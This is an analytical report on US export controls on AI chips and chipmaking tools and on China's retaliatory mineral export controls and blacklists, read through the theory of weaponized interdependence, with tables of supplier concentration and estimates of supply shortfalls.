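# Retaliatory export controls and counter-chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain

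## What a chokepoint is, and where AI chip production has them

The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on and to the machines that make them. China refines most of the world's supply of several metals that electronics makers need, and it has answered some of the American restrictions with export controls on gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths, and with a blacklist of foreign firms. Each government uses its control over part of a shared supply chain to pressure the other. This is usually called weaponized interdependence, a term the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced in *Weaponized Interdependence* for a state's use of its authority over central points in global economic networks to coerce others.

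The same supply chain matters for AI compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for this approach on four properties of computing hardware: large amounts of it are easy to detect, owners can keep others from using it, regulators can count it, and very few firms make it.

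### Hubs, and what a state can do with them

A network consists of nodes (a bank, a server, a factory) and the ties between them, along which money, data or goods travel. Farrell and Newman think globalization concentrated these ties in a few hubs, which are nodes with far more connections than the rest. Earlier, more hopeful writers on globalization had expected ties to multiply in every direction, until countries depended on one another about equally and nobody gained much by threatening to pull out. Hubs form because a newcomer to a growing network is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties than to one that has few, and small early differences compound. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, which reinforces the hubs and makes them hard to leave. Even someone who has found a better alternative gets little use from it until most other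 users move as well.

A chokepoint can form without any government planning it. European and American banks started SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, in 1973 because they did not want to depend on a system that one New York bank was building. They ended up creating a much larger dependence. SWIFT had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

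To exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and suitable domestic institutions, such as an agency with the legal power to give orders to the firm that runs the hub. A state with both can learn about others from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). It can also cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it (the chokepoint effect).

SWIFT let the United States and its European allies both monitor financial transactions and cut banks off from the network. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for evidence of terrorist financing. SWIFT kept a copy of the records in Virginia, which made them easier to obtain. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and reconnecting them became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations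 that followed. Farrell and Newman stress that the United States and Europe needed each other because SWIFT is based in Belgium. Their own account of 2018 weakens this point a little, because SWIFT dropped important Iranian institutions that year after the United States threatened sanctions over European objections.

The internet gave the United States only the panopticon effect. Much of the world's data passes through American companies and cable landings, and American intelligence agencies collected it on a huge scale. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, said "this is a home game for us". But Washington had no institution that could order those companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman take the contrast with SWIFT as support for their second condition. That support is weaker than it looks, because they also report that successive administrations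 thought an open internet served American interests, so the United States may have left other countries connected by choice rather than for lack of an institution.

Control of a hub differs from two more familiar kinds of power. A country with a large market can threaten to keep foreigners out of it, and a country that supplies a good can threaten a buyer who has no other source. In either case the target may turn to third countries, as Iran could have done if the United States and Europe had only closed their own banks to it. Control of a hub also blocks access to third countries. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, makes the same distinction by saying that a two-country relationship has more exits than a system-wide network. He also warns that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized".

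Farrell and Newman themselves say the theory does not cover commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure to be traded. Their example is oil, whose market is too diverse and liquid to offer a single point of control. Industries that never became international also offer little leverage, and a state that trades little with the world has less to lose from exclusion.

Farrell and Newman also expected the targets to respond. States that had suffered this treatment, or feared it, might isolate themselves from the network, try to turn network effects back on the stronger state, or reshape the network so that they were less exposed and others more so. By 2019, for example, the Chinese government had already begun to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers. Turning network effects back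 on the stronger state requires a counter-chokepoint, which is a chokepoint that the target of another state's restrictions holds and can use in reply. Farrell and Newman declined to predict which response any given state would choose, but they already counted China among the few powers that increasingly had hubs to exploit.

### From design file to data centre

Their two worked cases were payments and data, and they mentioned supply chains only in passing. Whether chip production has hubs in the same sense depends on how few firms hold each stage and how hard it is to go around them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts many of the stages on a common scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each supplier's share of the market and adds up the squares:

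HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities regard a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Economists have long objected that concentration alone does not prove power, since customers may be able to switch to something else. Akimitsu answers that each of these stages is a single step with few or no ready substitutes, which seems right for lithography but less obviously so for cloud services.

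The figures below are Akimitsu's, mostly for 2025. The memory row uses shares for the second quarter of 2026 from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, and its index is based on those shares.

| Stage | Leading holders | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics (all US-based; Mentor has a German owner) | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
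| AI accelerators | Nvidia (US) | 86% | n.a. |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
| Chipmaking equipment as a whole | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASML | 70% (five firms) | n.a. |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) and others | 90% (five firms) | n.a. |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% (all Taiwan) | n.a. |
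| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | about 3,900 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

Chip production begins with a design. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and a modern one has tens of billions of transistors. Engineers at Nvidia or a competitor decide what the chip should do, and design software turns their decisions into a layout that a factory can print.

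The factory prints a chip's pattern on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, it coats the disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive film for which Japanese firms are important suppliers, then projects the pattern onto it, washes and etches. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. One missing input can stop every step after it. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. American firms that make machines for deposition, etching and inspection are strong enough that *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists them beside ASML as chokepoints, together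 with Cymer, an American maker of light sources for lithography machines.

TSMC manufactures most of the chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026, it had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market across all chip generations, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Leading-edge production is even more concentrated, although the 92 percent in the table comes from a 2021 study and may have changed since.

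An AI accelerator needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) states that TSMC's advanced packaging has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Suppliers' positions change faster in the memory market, where Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reported that Samsung had risen to a third of revenue. This rivalry changes little for a buyer under sanctions, because the competitors are two South Korean firms and an American one.

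The finished accelerators go into servers, and thousands of them have to work as a single machine. Copper wires carry data between them over short distances. Optical links carry it over longer ones, using small lasers to turn electrical signals into light and detectors to turn the light back into electrical signals. Manufacturers commonly build these lasers from compounds of gallium or indium instead of silicon, so this stage depends on minor metals in a way that the processor does not. Akimitsu's table of the chip and compute chain has no row for optical links, and it is harder to say who, if anyone, could close this stage to others.

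The last stage is the data centre. Three American cloud companies have large shares of this market, but the index is below the official threshold. Electricity may be the tighter constraint, because a typical new American power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. This wait is a bottleneck but not a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, because it slows anyone building in America and does not give any state a way to shut out a chosen rival abroad.

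Chinese firms lead none of the stages in the table. Their role is further upstream, in raw materials. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, though it is debatable whether such a monopoly counts as a hub.

### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States used its position in this chain against China when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting exports. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* breaks the rule down into four "chokeholds", on chips, design software, chipmaking tools and the components of those tools.

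The rule covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition excluded powerful chips for games consoles, which work alone, but included those that data centres connect together. Sellers needed an export licence, or government permission, to sell a covered chip to anyone in China. Officials told them to expect refusal, so the requirement was in practice a ban. The rule also covered equipment for making processors of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are newer), with separate limits for two kinds of memory. It also restricted what American citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories; Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists this restriction as one of the rule's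 four legal parts.

The chokeholds make sense only together. A month earlier, when only the chip restrictions were public, critics objected that the restrictions would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. That was a good objection to the chip restrictions alone. Under the full rule, a Chinese designer with plenty of customers would still need software to design an advanced chip and a factory to make it. The factory would need foreign tools, and a Chinese toolmaker would need foreign parts.

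Because TSMC is not an American company, the United States had to extend its legal reach to meet the first of Farrell and Newman's conditions, jurisdiction. The rule applied to goods made abroad if they were the "direct product" of American technology, software or plant, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in a client briefing, *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Every advanced chip factory relies on American equipment, so a factory in Taiwan that made a forbidden design for a Chinese customer risked losing access to that equipment. Unlike an ordinary refusal to sell, the rule was extraterritorial and closed other countries' factories to China as well as American ones. BIS met the second condition through its licensing powers and lists of restricted firms.

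The controls have had mixed results so far. In 2022, CSIS read the rule as an attempt to put the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, out of business. A year later, a Chinese factory was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. Sastry and colleagues report that some observers blamed the controls for this advance, while others pointed out that China had been working towards independence long before the controls. SMIC is now the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, with 5.4 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and revenue up by a fifth on the previous quarter. But 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, reported for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that this growth came mainly from chips for PCs, flash memory and the supporting parts of AI servers. SMIC has survived as a business, but that is little evidence of how close it is to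 TSMC at the leading edge.

Enforcement is the weaker side of the American position. In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but shell companies bought them instead. That failure is part of why the 2022 rule covered all of China. A wider ban still depends on knowing where chips go after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls presuppose an ability to verify end users, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud, but do not provide it. The United States can refuse to sell chips but has trouble seeing what happens to them afterwards. It had the opposite problem with the internet, where it could watch but had no means of cutting anyone off.

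## China's retaliatory controls, from licences to extraterritorial rules

A Chinese firm that wants to export gallium must first tell the government who will use the metal and for what purpose. This licensing system lets officials identify buyers and block sales to them, giving China versions of both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

### How a licence works

In October 2020 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted China's first general statute on export controls, the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It covers military goods, nuclear goods and "dual-use items", which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on an official list. Officials can also place an unlisted product under temporary control for up to two years at a time, or ban sales to a particular country or firm. Article 44 makes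 foreign organisations liable for breaking the law, and Article 48 allows countermeasures against a country that harms China's security or interests by "abusing export control measures". According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), the drafters already had American tariffs and export controls in mind when they began public consultation in 2017.

The State Council set out the working details four years later in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on December 1, 2024. It put the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in charge of dual-use licences. An ordinary licence covers one sale to one end user and lasts at most a year. An exporter with a good compliance system and steady customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated sales for up to three years.

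Each applicant submits the contract, a technical description of the goods and documents certifying the end user and end use. MOFCOM may require the buyer's own government to certify those documents. The buyer promises not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission, and after shipment the exporter reports their arrival, installation and use. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide, but officials can delay a sale for months without refusing it. The 45 days exclude time spent consulting experts or inspecting the buyer, and the deadline does not apply to sales important enough to need the State Council's approval. It also does not apply to sales to buyers on a watchlist, where buyers can be placed for failing to cooperate with an inspection.

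The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese policymakers used their early mineral licences as "mapping tools" to measure where the materials went and how much foreign industry depended on them. The licence forms would allow this. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission in *Security Holism* that few companies know who supplies their suppliers. MOFCOM may therefore know parts of some supply chains better than the American firms at the end of them. Its information is still incomplete, because a declared end user can quietly resell the materials.

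The 2024 regulation also bars anyone in China from accepting a foreign government's on-site inspection over export controls without MOFCOM's consent. BIS needs these visits to find out where restricted chips have gone, so the rule further weakens an already weak part of American enforcement.

### Telling a reply from an ordinary control

A retaliatory export control is a limit that a state puts on exports in response to another state's measure, whatever legal reason it gives for the limit. Combs, who heads supply chain research at the consultancy Trivium China, warns that many Chinese controls are not retaliatory and follow normal international practice for hazardous or dual-use goods. In December 2023, for instance, China blocked exports of equipment for processing rare earths, seventeen metals used in strong magnets and many other products. Combs says China did this to protect its industry,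 and gives the same reason for a January 2025 proposal to restrict battery technology.

Timing, target and stated reason all help to distinguish retaliatory controls from others, but the stated reason helps least. Articles 9 and 10 of the 2020 law allow officials to impose temporary controls and bans only to safeguard national security and interests or to meet international obligations such as non-proliferation, so MOFCOM has to give such a reason whether or not it is retaliating. It did so in its notices of December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025, none of which cited Article 48, the clause on countermeasures. China may also give security reasons because trade rules make an exception for security, and it lost a World Trade Organization case over its rare-earth export restrictions in 2014.

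The table lists each main control beside the most recent foreign measure before it. Most dates up to April 2025 come from Combs's timeline.

| Announced | Chinese control | Destinations | Preceding foreign measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | All | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools, June 30 | 3 days |
| October 20, 2023 | Licences for graphite | All | Second round of US chip controls, October 17 | 3 days |
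| August 15, 2024 | Licences for antimony | All | No single measure | n.a. |
| December 3, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Third round of US chip controls, December 2 | 1 day |
| February 4, 2025 | Licences for indium and four other metals | All | US tariff of 10 percent, February 1 | 3 days |
| April 4, 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | All | US global tariffs, April 2 | 2 days |
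| October 9, 2025 | Rules on rare earths, including foreign goods that contain them | All | US restrictions on subsidiaries of listed firms (the Affiliates Rule), September 29 | 10 days |

A short gap between a Chinese control and an earlier foreign one is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because the United States and its allies have acted so often that almost any Chinese announcement would soon follow one of their measures. Combs also argues that China responded faster as its legal framework matured, but this depends on which measure is treated as the trigger. The gallium and germanium licences came nine months after the American chip rule of October 2022 but three days after the Dutch one.

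### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) counts eight gallium items and six germanium items in the July 2023 announcement, which took effect on August 1. Exporters applied for licences through their provincial commerce department, which forwarded the applications to MOFCOM.

Three days after the announcement, MOFCOM spokeswoman Shu Jueting told reporters that the measure "does not target any specific country" and that China had notified the United States and the European Union beforehand (MOFCOM, 2023). Asked about AI chips later in the briefing, Shu accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress China's chip industry. In an interview published by the state newspaper China Daily, former vice-minister of commerce Wei Jianguo called the licences "just the beginning of China's countermeasures"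 and promised more if technology restrictions became tougher (Ma, 2023, *Former vice-minister of commerce*). Wei no longer spoke for the ministry, but a state newspaper is unlikely to publish an interpretation that the government rejects. The interview, the timing and the choice of two chip materials make retaliation for the American, Japanese and Dutch controls the most likely explanation. The licence requirement applied to exports to all countries, which is consistent with both retaliation against a coalition and MOFCOM's denial.

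China's graphite export licences of October 2023 are harder to attribute to a single trigger. They came three days after new American chip controls, but the European Union had opened an investigation into Chinese electric vehicles two weeks earlier, and graphite matters far more to car batteries than to processors.

Antimony is a metal that arms makers use in ammunition and night-vision equipment. China's rule restricting its export from September 15, 2024 also covered presses and technology for making synthetic diamond, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export Controls on Antimony and Other Items* (2025). MOFCOM again denied targeting any country but, according to ABC News' *China will limit exports of antimony*, said it opposed the use of Chinese goods to undermine China's sovereignty, security and development. DigiTimes reported that the control was widely seen as retaliation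 for chip restrictions, while Combs describes it more loosely as a warning in a period of rising tension. Combs's reading seems better, since no specific chip measure preceded the rule and antimony's main strategic uses are military.

### The ban of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three software tools and advanced memory chips. It also added 140 Chinese companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need licences they are unlikely to get. The next day China published *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which barred sales of any dual-use item to the American military. The notice also stopped sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. It ordered only stricter checks for graphite, although Combs's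 timeline counts graphite among the banned materials.

The ban's timing, its target and official comment all suggest retaliation. The ban named only the United States and came a day after US chip controls. At a press conference that day, MOFCOM accused the United States of having "politicized and weaponized" trade and technology. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls the ban the first time China used mineral controls to respond directly to technology restrictions, but it also describes the 2023 licences as retaliation. The two statements are compatible if "directly" means that China named its target. The speed of the ban suggests that China had prepared for it, since the regulation that organised the licensing system had taken effect only two days earlier.

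The notice also made anyone in any country liable for passing the banned Chinese materials to an American buyer. This extraterritorial rule covered Chinese gallium shipped through a third country, but not foreign products containing it. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

### Indium and rare earths in the tariff war

China imposed its next two controls in response to tariffs. On February 4, 2025, three days after President Trump announced an additional 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, MOFCOM required licences to export indium, tungsten, tellurium, bismuth and molybdenum. The requirement was part of a package that, according to Thompson Hine's *China Announces Retaliatory Tariffs and Other Trade Actions Against the U.S* (2025), also included tariffs on American coal, gas, oil, farm machinery and vehicles, an antitrust investigation of Google and the blacklisting of two American companies.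 MOFCOM told the state news agency Xinhua that the licences were common international practice, but this is unlikely to explain their timing.

Indium is used in the lasers of optical links, so China's control on it could affect the chip supply chain. That use is only weak evidence that China imposed the control in response to chip restrictions.

The same caution applies to MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which required licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium from April 4. It covered the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, magnets made with three of them, and sputtering targets, which are discs from which a machine knocks atoms to coat a surface with a thin film. Chip factories use this process, and one of the customs codes MOFCOM gave for the targets falls under the international heading for chipmaking machinery. But the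 announcement came two days after Trump's global tariffs, and Combs judged that China chose the seven elements mainly for their effect on defence and aerospace.

Combs explains that China added such controls to its own tariffs because it sells much more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariff rates hurt Chinese exporters more than American ones. Mineral controls can offset this disadvantage at relatively little cost to China.

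### The October 2025 rules

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists. Until then a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. MOFCOM complained that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

China's largest set of controls followed on October 9, covering five more rare earths, rare-earth processing equipment and technology, battery materials and superhard materials. The most ambitious part was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which required foreign firms to obtain Chinese permission for some sales between two places outside mainland China. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* identifies the notice as the first practical use of Article 49 of the 2024 regulation, which lets MOFCOM control foreign goods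 that contain Chinese materials or depend on Chinese technology.

The notice covered three groups of goods:

- foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value;
- listed items made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology;
- listed items of Chinese origin that a foreign firm wanted to export again.

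The last of these took effect immediately. The other two were due to take effect on December 1, but China suspended the whole package on November 7, so it never enforced the 0.1 percent threshold.

A $1,000 motor would have crossed that threshold if its magnets contained $1 worth of the listed rare earths. A $30,000 accelerator would have needed $30 worth, and finished chips are not on the list of controlled items anyway. The declaration that sellers had to pass on with their goods went beyond the list by applying the same threshold to anything usable on its own that a buyer made from a controlled part. Even so, a $200 million chipmaking machine would have had to contain $200,000 worth of the listed rare earths, so a replacement motor for the machine might have needed a licence when the machine itself did not.

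MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse licences for military users, firms on its own restricted lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by those firms. It would decide case by case on items for developing or producing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on items for the equipment and materials used to make and test them. It would also decide case by case on items for AI research with potential military uses. The chip clause resembled the American rule of October 2022 but was milder, because applications under that rule were almost certain to be refused. A chipmaker would have had to disclose what it was making and then wait, with no presumption of approval or refusal. The AI clause was vaguer, because much general-purpose AI research has some potential military use.

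The declarations would have extended the panopticon effect along the supply chain by requiring each seller to tell the next recipient what share of an item's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. The Chinese term translated as "foreign" also includes Taiwan, so the rules would have applied to suppliers of TSMC's factories there.

It is unclear whether China could have enforced all this. China could threaten to withhold rare earths from violators, much as the United States uses its direct product rule to threaten chip factories with the loss of equipment. But the Carnegie Endowment, writing before the October rules, thought China's capacity to police foreign firms was probably quite limited in the short run.

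MOFCOM's initial explanation did not mention the Affiliates Rule. According to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), a spokesperson said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and that the controls would prevent this. The United States responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff, and MOFCOM then issued longer remarks on October 12. It called the rare-earth rules "normal actions", promised to approve compliant civilian sales, and used the word "countermeasures" only for a separate set of Chinese port fees. It also accused Washington of adding "a string of new restrictive measures" in just 20 days, including the Affiliates Rule, and pointed out that American rules on foreign-made goods can apply at a threshold of zero, which is stricter than China's 0.1 percent.

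The 50 percent clause on subsidiaries is the best textual evidence that the October rules were a response to the Affiliates Rule, because it copies that rule's central mechanism. But ten days is little time to write rules this long, and Combs had suggested in April that China prepared controls in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. China probably had most of the text already and timed its release in response to the Affiliates Rule, which perhaps also influenced the 50 percent clause. MOFCOM also complained about new blacklistings and American port fees. The Affiliates Rule helps enforce chip controls but covers much other trade too, so the October rules were more clearly a response to American export controls in general than to chip controls in particular.

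### The Unreliable Entity List

The Unreliable Entity List, which MOFCOM set up in September 2020, targets foreign firms and organisations rather than goods. MOFCOM can list a firm for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese company in breach of normal market principles. It can then bar the firm from trading with or investing in China, refuse its staff entry and impose fines. A separate "control list" under the export control law only stops a firm from receiving controlled goods.

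MOFCOM made its first listings over arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2023 it named Lockheed Martin and a missile-making unit of Raytheon, and it later added other American defence contractors for the same reason. Combs finds that sanctions on such contractors have little effect on either country. The firms had little business in China to lose, although a trade ban could matter more if it cut them off from Chinese materials.

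The two companies in the February 2025 tariff package were PVH, which owns the clothing brand Calvin Klein, and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. MOFCOM accused them of discriminating against Chinese firms, and it had been investigating PVH since the previous September over a suspected boycott of cotton from Xinjiang, so the tariffs may explain when it acted against the companies more than why.

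The listing most relevant to semiconductors came on October 9, 2025, the day of the rare-earth rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* counts fourteen companies in that round. One was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In 2023 it identified the 7-nanometre Chinese processor in a Huawei phone. Days before the listing, it had reported finding components from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix in Huawei's AI processors. Such findings help American officials see where their export controls are failing.

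MOFCOM collectively accused the listed firms of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile statements about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. The last charge fits TechInsights well. The listing also barred people and organisations in China from supplying the firm with data or sensitive information, a penalty better suited to a company that studies chips than to an arms dealer. The case for a link to the chip controls is therefore strong, but it rests on inference from the firm's work and the type of penalty, because MOFCOM did not tie any one charge to TechInsights alone.

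### Refusals to buy

China's best-known direct action against an American chipmaker was a restriction on purchases rather than an export control. In May 2023, its internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Many observers saw this as a reply to the American chip controls of October 2022.

The Carnegie Endowment says undeclared import bans were China's main economic weapon until 2023, and lists bans on Norwegian salmon, Philippine bananas, Canadian canola and Australian barley and wine. Even a declared ban, like the one on Micron, gives China less leverage than a chokepoint, because Micron could offer the same memory to customers elsewhere and its Chinese customers could turn to Samsung or SK hynix. A gallium buyer who cannot get a Chinese licence has far fewer alternative suppliers.

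## How far the controls can hold back AI chips and data centres

China's share of world production, the figure people usually quote for a controlled mineral, is a poor guide on its own to the harm a cut-off would do. The harm also depends on how fast other producers can expand, how much buyers have stockpiled, and how much of the blocked material still reaches them through third countries.

### A rough calculation

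Suppose, purely for illustration, that the controlling state supplies a share s of what foreign buyers use and then stops selling, while other producers expand their output by a fraction g. The buyers' shortfall is

shortfall = 1 − (1 − s)(1 + g)

If other producers raise their output by 50 percent (g = 0.5), the shortfall is 91 percent when the share s is 0.94 and 40 percent when s is 0.60. To close the gap, they would have to raise output to about 17 times its original level when s is 0.94, and to 2.5 times when s is 0.60.

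If half of the controlled supply leaks out through third countries, the shortfall drops from 91 to 44 percent at a share of 0.94, and from 40 to 10 percent at a share of 0.60. Against a near-monopolist, smuggling and resale help buyers far more than new production does, at least at first. In the 0.94 case, leakage removed 47 percentage points of the shortfall, while the other producers' expansion removed only three.

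Stockpiles delay the effects of the controls. A reserve equal to six months of normal use would last less than seven months if supply fell short by 91 percent, but 15 months if it fell short by 40 percent. This calculation leaves out price, and some buyers use less of a material, or stop using it, when it becomes expensive.

### Gallium and germanium

An AI processor is mainly silicon, though some advanced transistors contain a little germanium. Gallium and germanium matter more for the equipment around the processor. Gallium nitride makes efficient switches for the power supplies that step electricity down to the low voltages chips need. Gallium arsenide goes into lasers for short optical links. Germanium raises the refractive index of an optical fibre's core, which keeps the light inside. Data centres could use silicon power switches instead, with some loss of efficiency, and installed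 fibre lasts for years. A cut-off would therefore hurt makers of power equipment and optics well before it hurt makers of processors.

China has a near-monopoly of primary gallium but a smaller share of germanium, with estimates running from 60 percent (Mining.com, *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*) to 67 percent (CSIS, *Innovation Lightbulb*, 2023). The American defence stockpile held germanium but no gallium, according to a 2023 report cited by United Nations University.

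The US Geological Survey turned these differences into dollars in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). Its model supposes that all of China's net exports of a metal stop for up to a year, and first works out how the market outside China would adjust. The Survey estimated from past data that a 1 percent rise in the price of gallium reduces demand by about 0.53 percent and raises supply by about 0.40 percent. Both responses are weak, partly because producers extract gallium as a by-product of refining aluminium ore and cannot easily make more of it alone. With P for price and Q for quantity, and a prime for the values after the cut-off, the demand side is

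Q′/Q = (P′/P)^(−0.53)

The gallium price settles at about 2.6 times its old level, and the quantity available outside China falls by 39.5 percent.

The model then applies that shortage to a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another, and calculates how close production could stay to its previous pattern with the remaining metal. The estimated loss is $3.1 billion, or about 0.013 percent of American GDP, with a range from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Nearly half of it falls on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices account for only 6 percent of the loss. The rest is mostly lost output, because a device is worth far more than the gallium in it.

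The loss for germanium is only $0.4 billion, because other countries have more production, spare capacity and stocks. Stocks alone could replace 58 percent of China's exports. Losing both metals at once would cost $3.4 billion, slightly less than the sum of the two separate losses, because many of the same industries are affected either way.

The model's 39.5 percent shortage is far smaller than the rough formula would give for a near-monopolist, partly because China uses most of its gallium itself. In 2022 its net exports were 159 tonnes, while the world produced 638. The formula should use China's share of foreign consumption, which is lower than its share of world production. The model's figure is more believable because the model also accounts for stocks, spare capacity and the effect of price.

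The estimate is still hard to apply to AI. The model assumes that manufacturers further down the chain cannot redesign products to avoid the metal, so it probably overstates the loss. But a loss of 0.013 percent of GDP could include a serious shortage of one part that AI servers cannot run without, which a model of whole industries would not show.

The model also assumes that China stops selling to everyone. The ban of December 2024 named only the United States, so traders elsewhere could keep buying from China and resell to American customers, as they seem to have done with antimony. In the months after the ban, American customs records showed a steep rise in imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much antimony. The records list only the declared origin, so they cannot prove that the metal was Chinese, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. Antimony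 matters little for AI hardware, where it is mainly used as a flame retardant in plastics and circuit boards.

### Rare earths and the lesson of 2010

Rare earths enter the chip supply chain mostly through chipmaking machines. Lithography tools and wafer-handling robots use motors with strong permanent magnets, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to magnets that have to withstand heat. Yttrium oxide coatings protect the inner walls of etching machines from the plasma. China's export control list of April 2025 included all three elements.

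The magnets in a chipmaking tool last for years, so a magnet shortage would delay new tools and spare parts without affecting existing production. Chamber parts with yttrium-based coatings must be replaced as they wear out, so a yttrium shortage could affect working factories sooner. How soon depends on how much stock toolmakers and their suppliers hold, which outsiders can only guess.

An earlier rare-earth scare began in September 2010, when a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japanese traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese customs data do not show a clear collapse in imports. China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths at the time and was already cutting its export quotas. Prices rose, in some cases tenfold or more, by mid-2011,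 then lost most of the gain over the following year or so.

Buyers mostly faced a period of very high prices, rather than the near-total shortfall that the rough formula would predict from China's 97 percent share. Smugglers got material out of China despite the quotas. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, and other users found they could use less or switch to substitutes. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer that is still in business.

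But much of the adaptation did not last once prices fell. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015, and China kept its dominance of the later processing stages. A new mine or refinery is a risky investment when the dominant supplier can lower prices by exporting more. The episode is good evidence that buyers can get through a year or two of restrictions, but not that they will use the time to end their dependence. Chip equipment may also be harder to adapt than the products affected in 2010, because toolmakers have to test any new material before using it in machines worth many millions of dollars.

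### Indium phosphide

Of China's export controls, the one on indium phosphide has most clearly affected AI infrastructure, though the material gets less attention than rare earths. Manufacturers build many of the lasers and fast light detectors for data-centre optical links on thin discs of indium phosphide, called substrates. Reuters' *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* describes the material as having no substitute in this role. Since February 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for every order.

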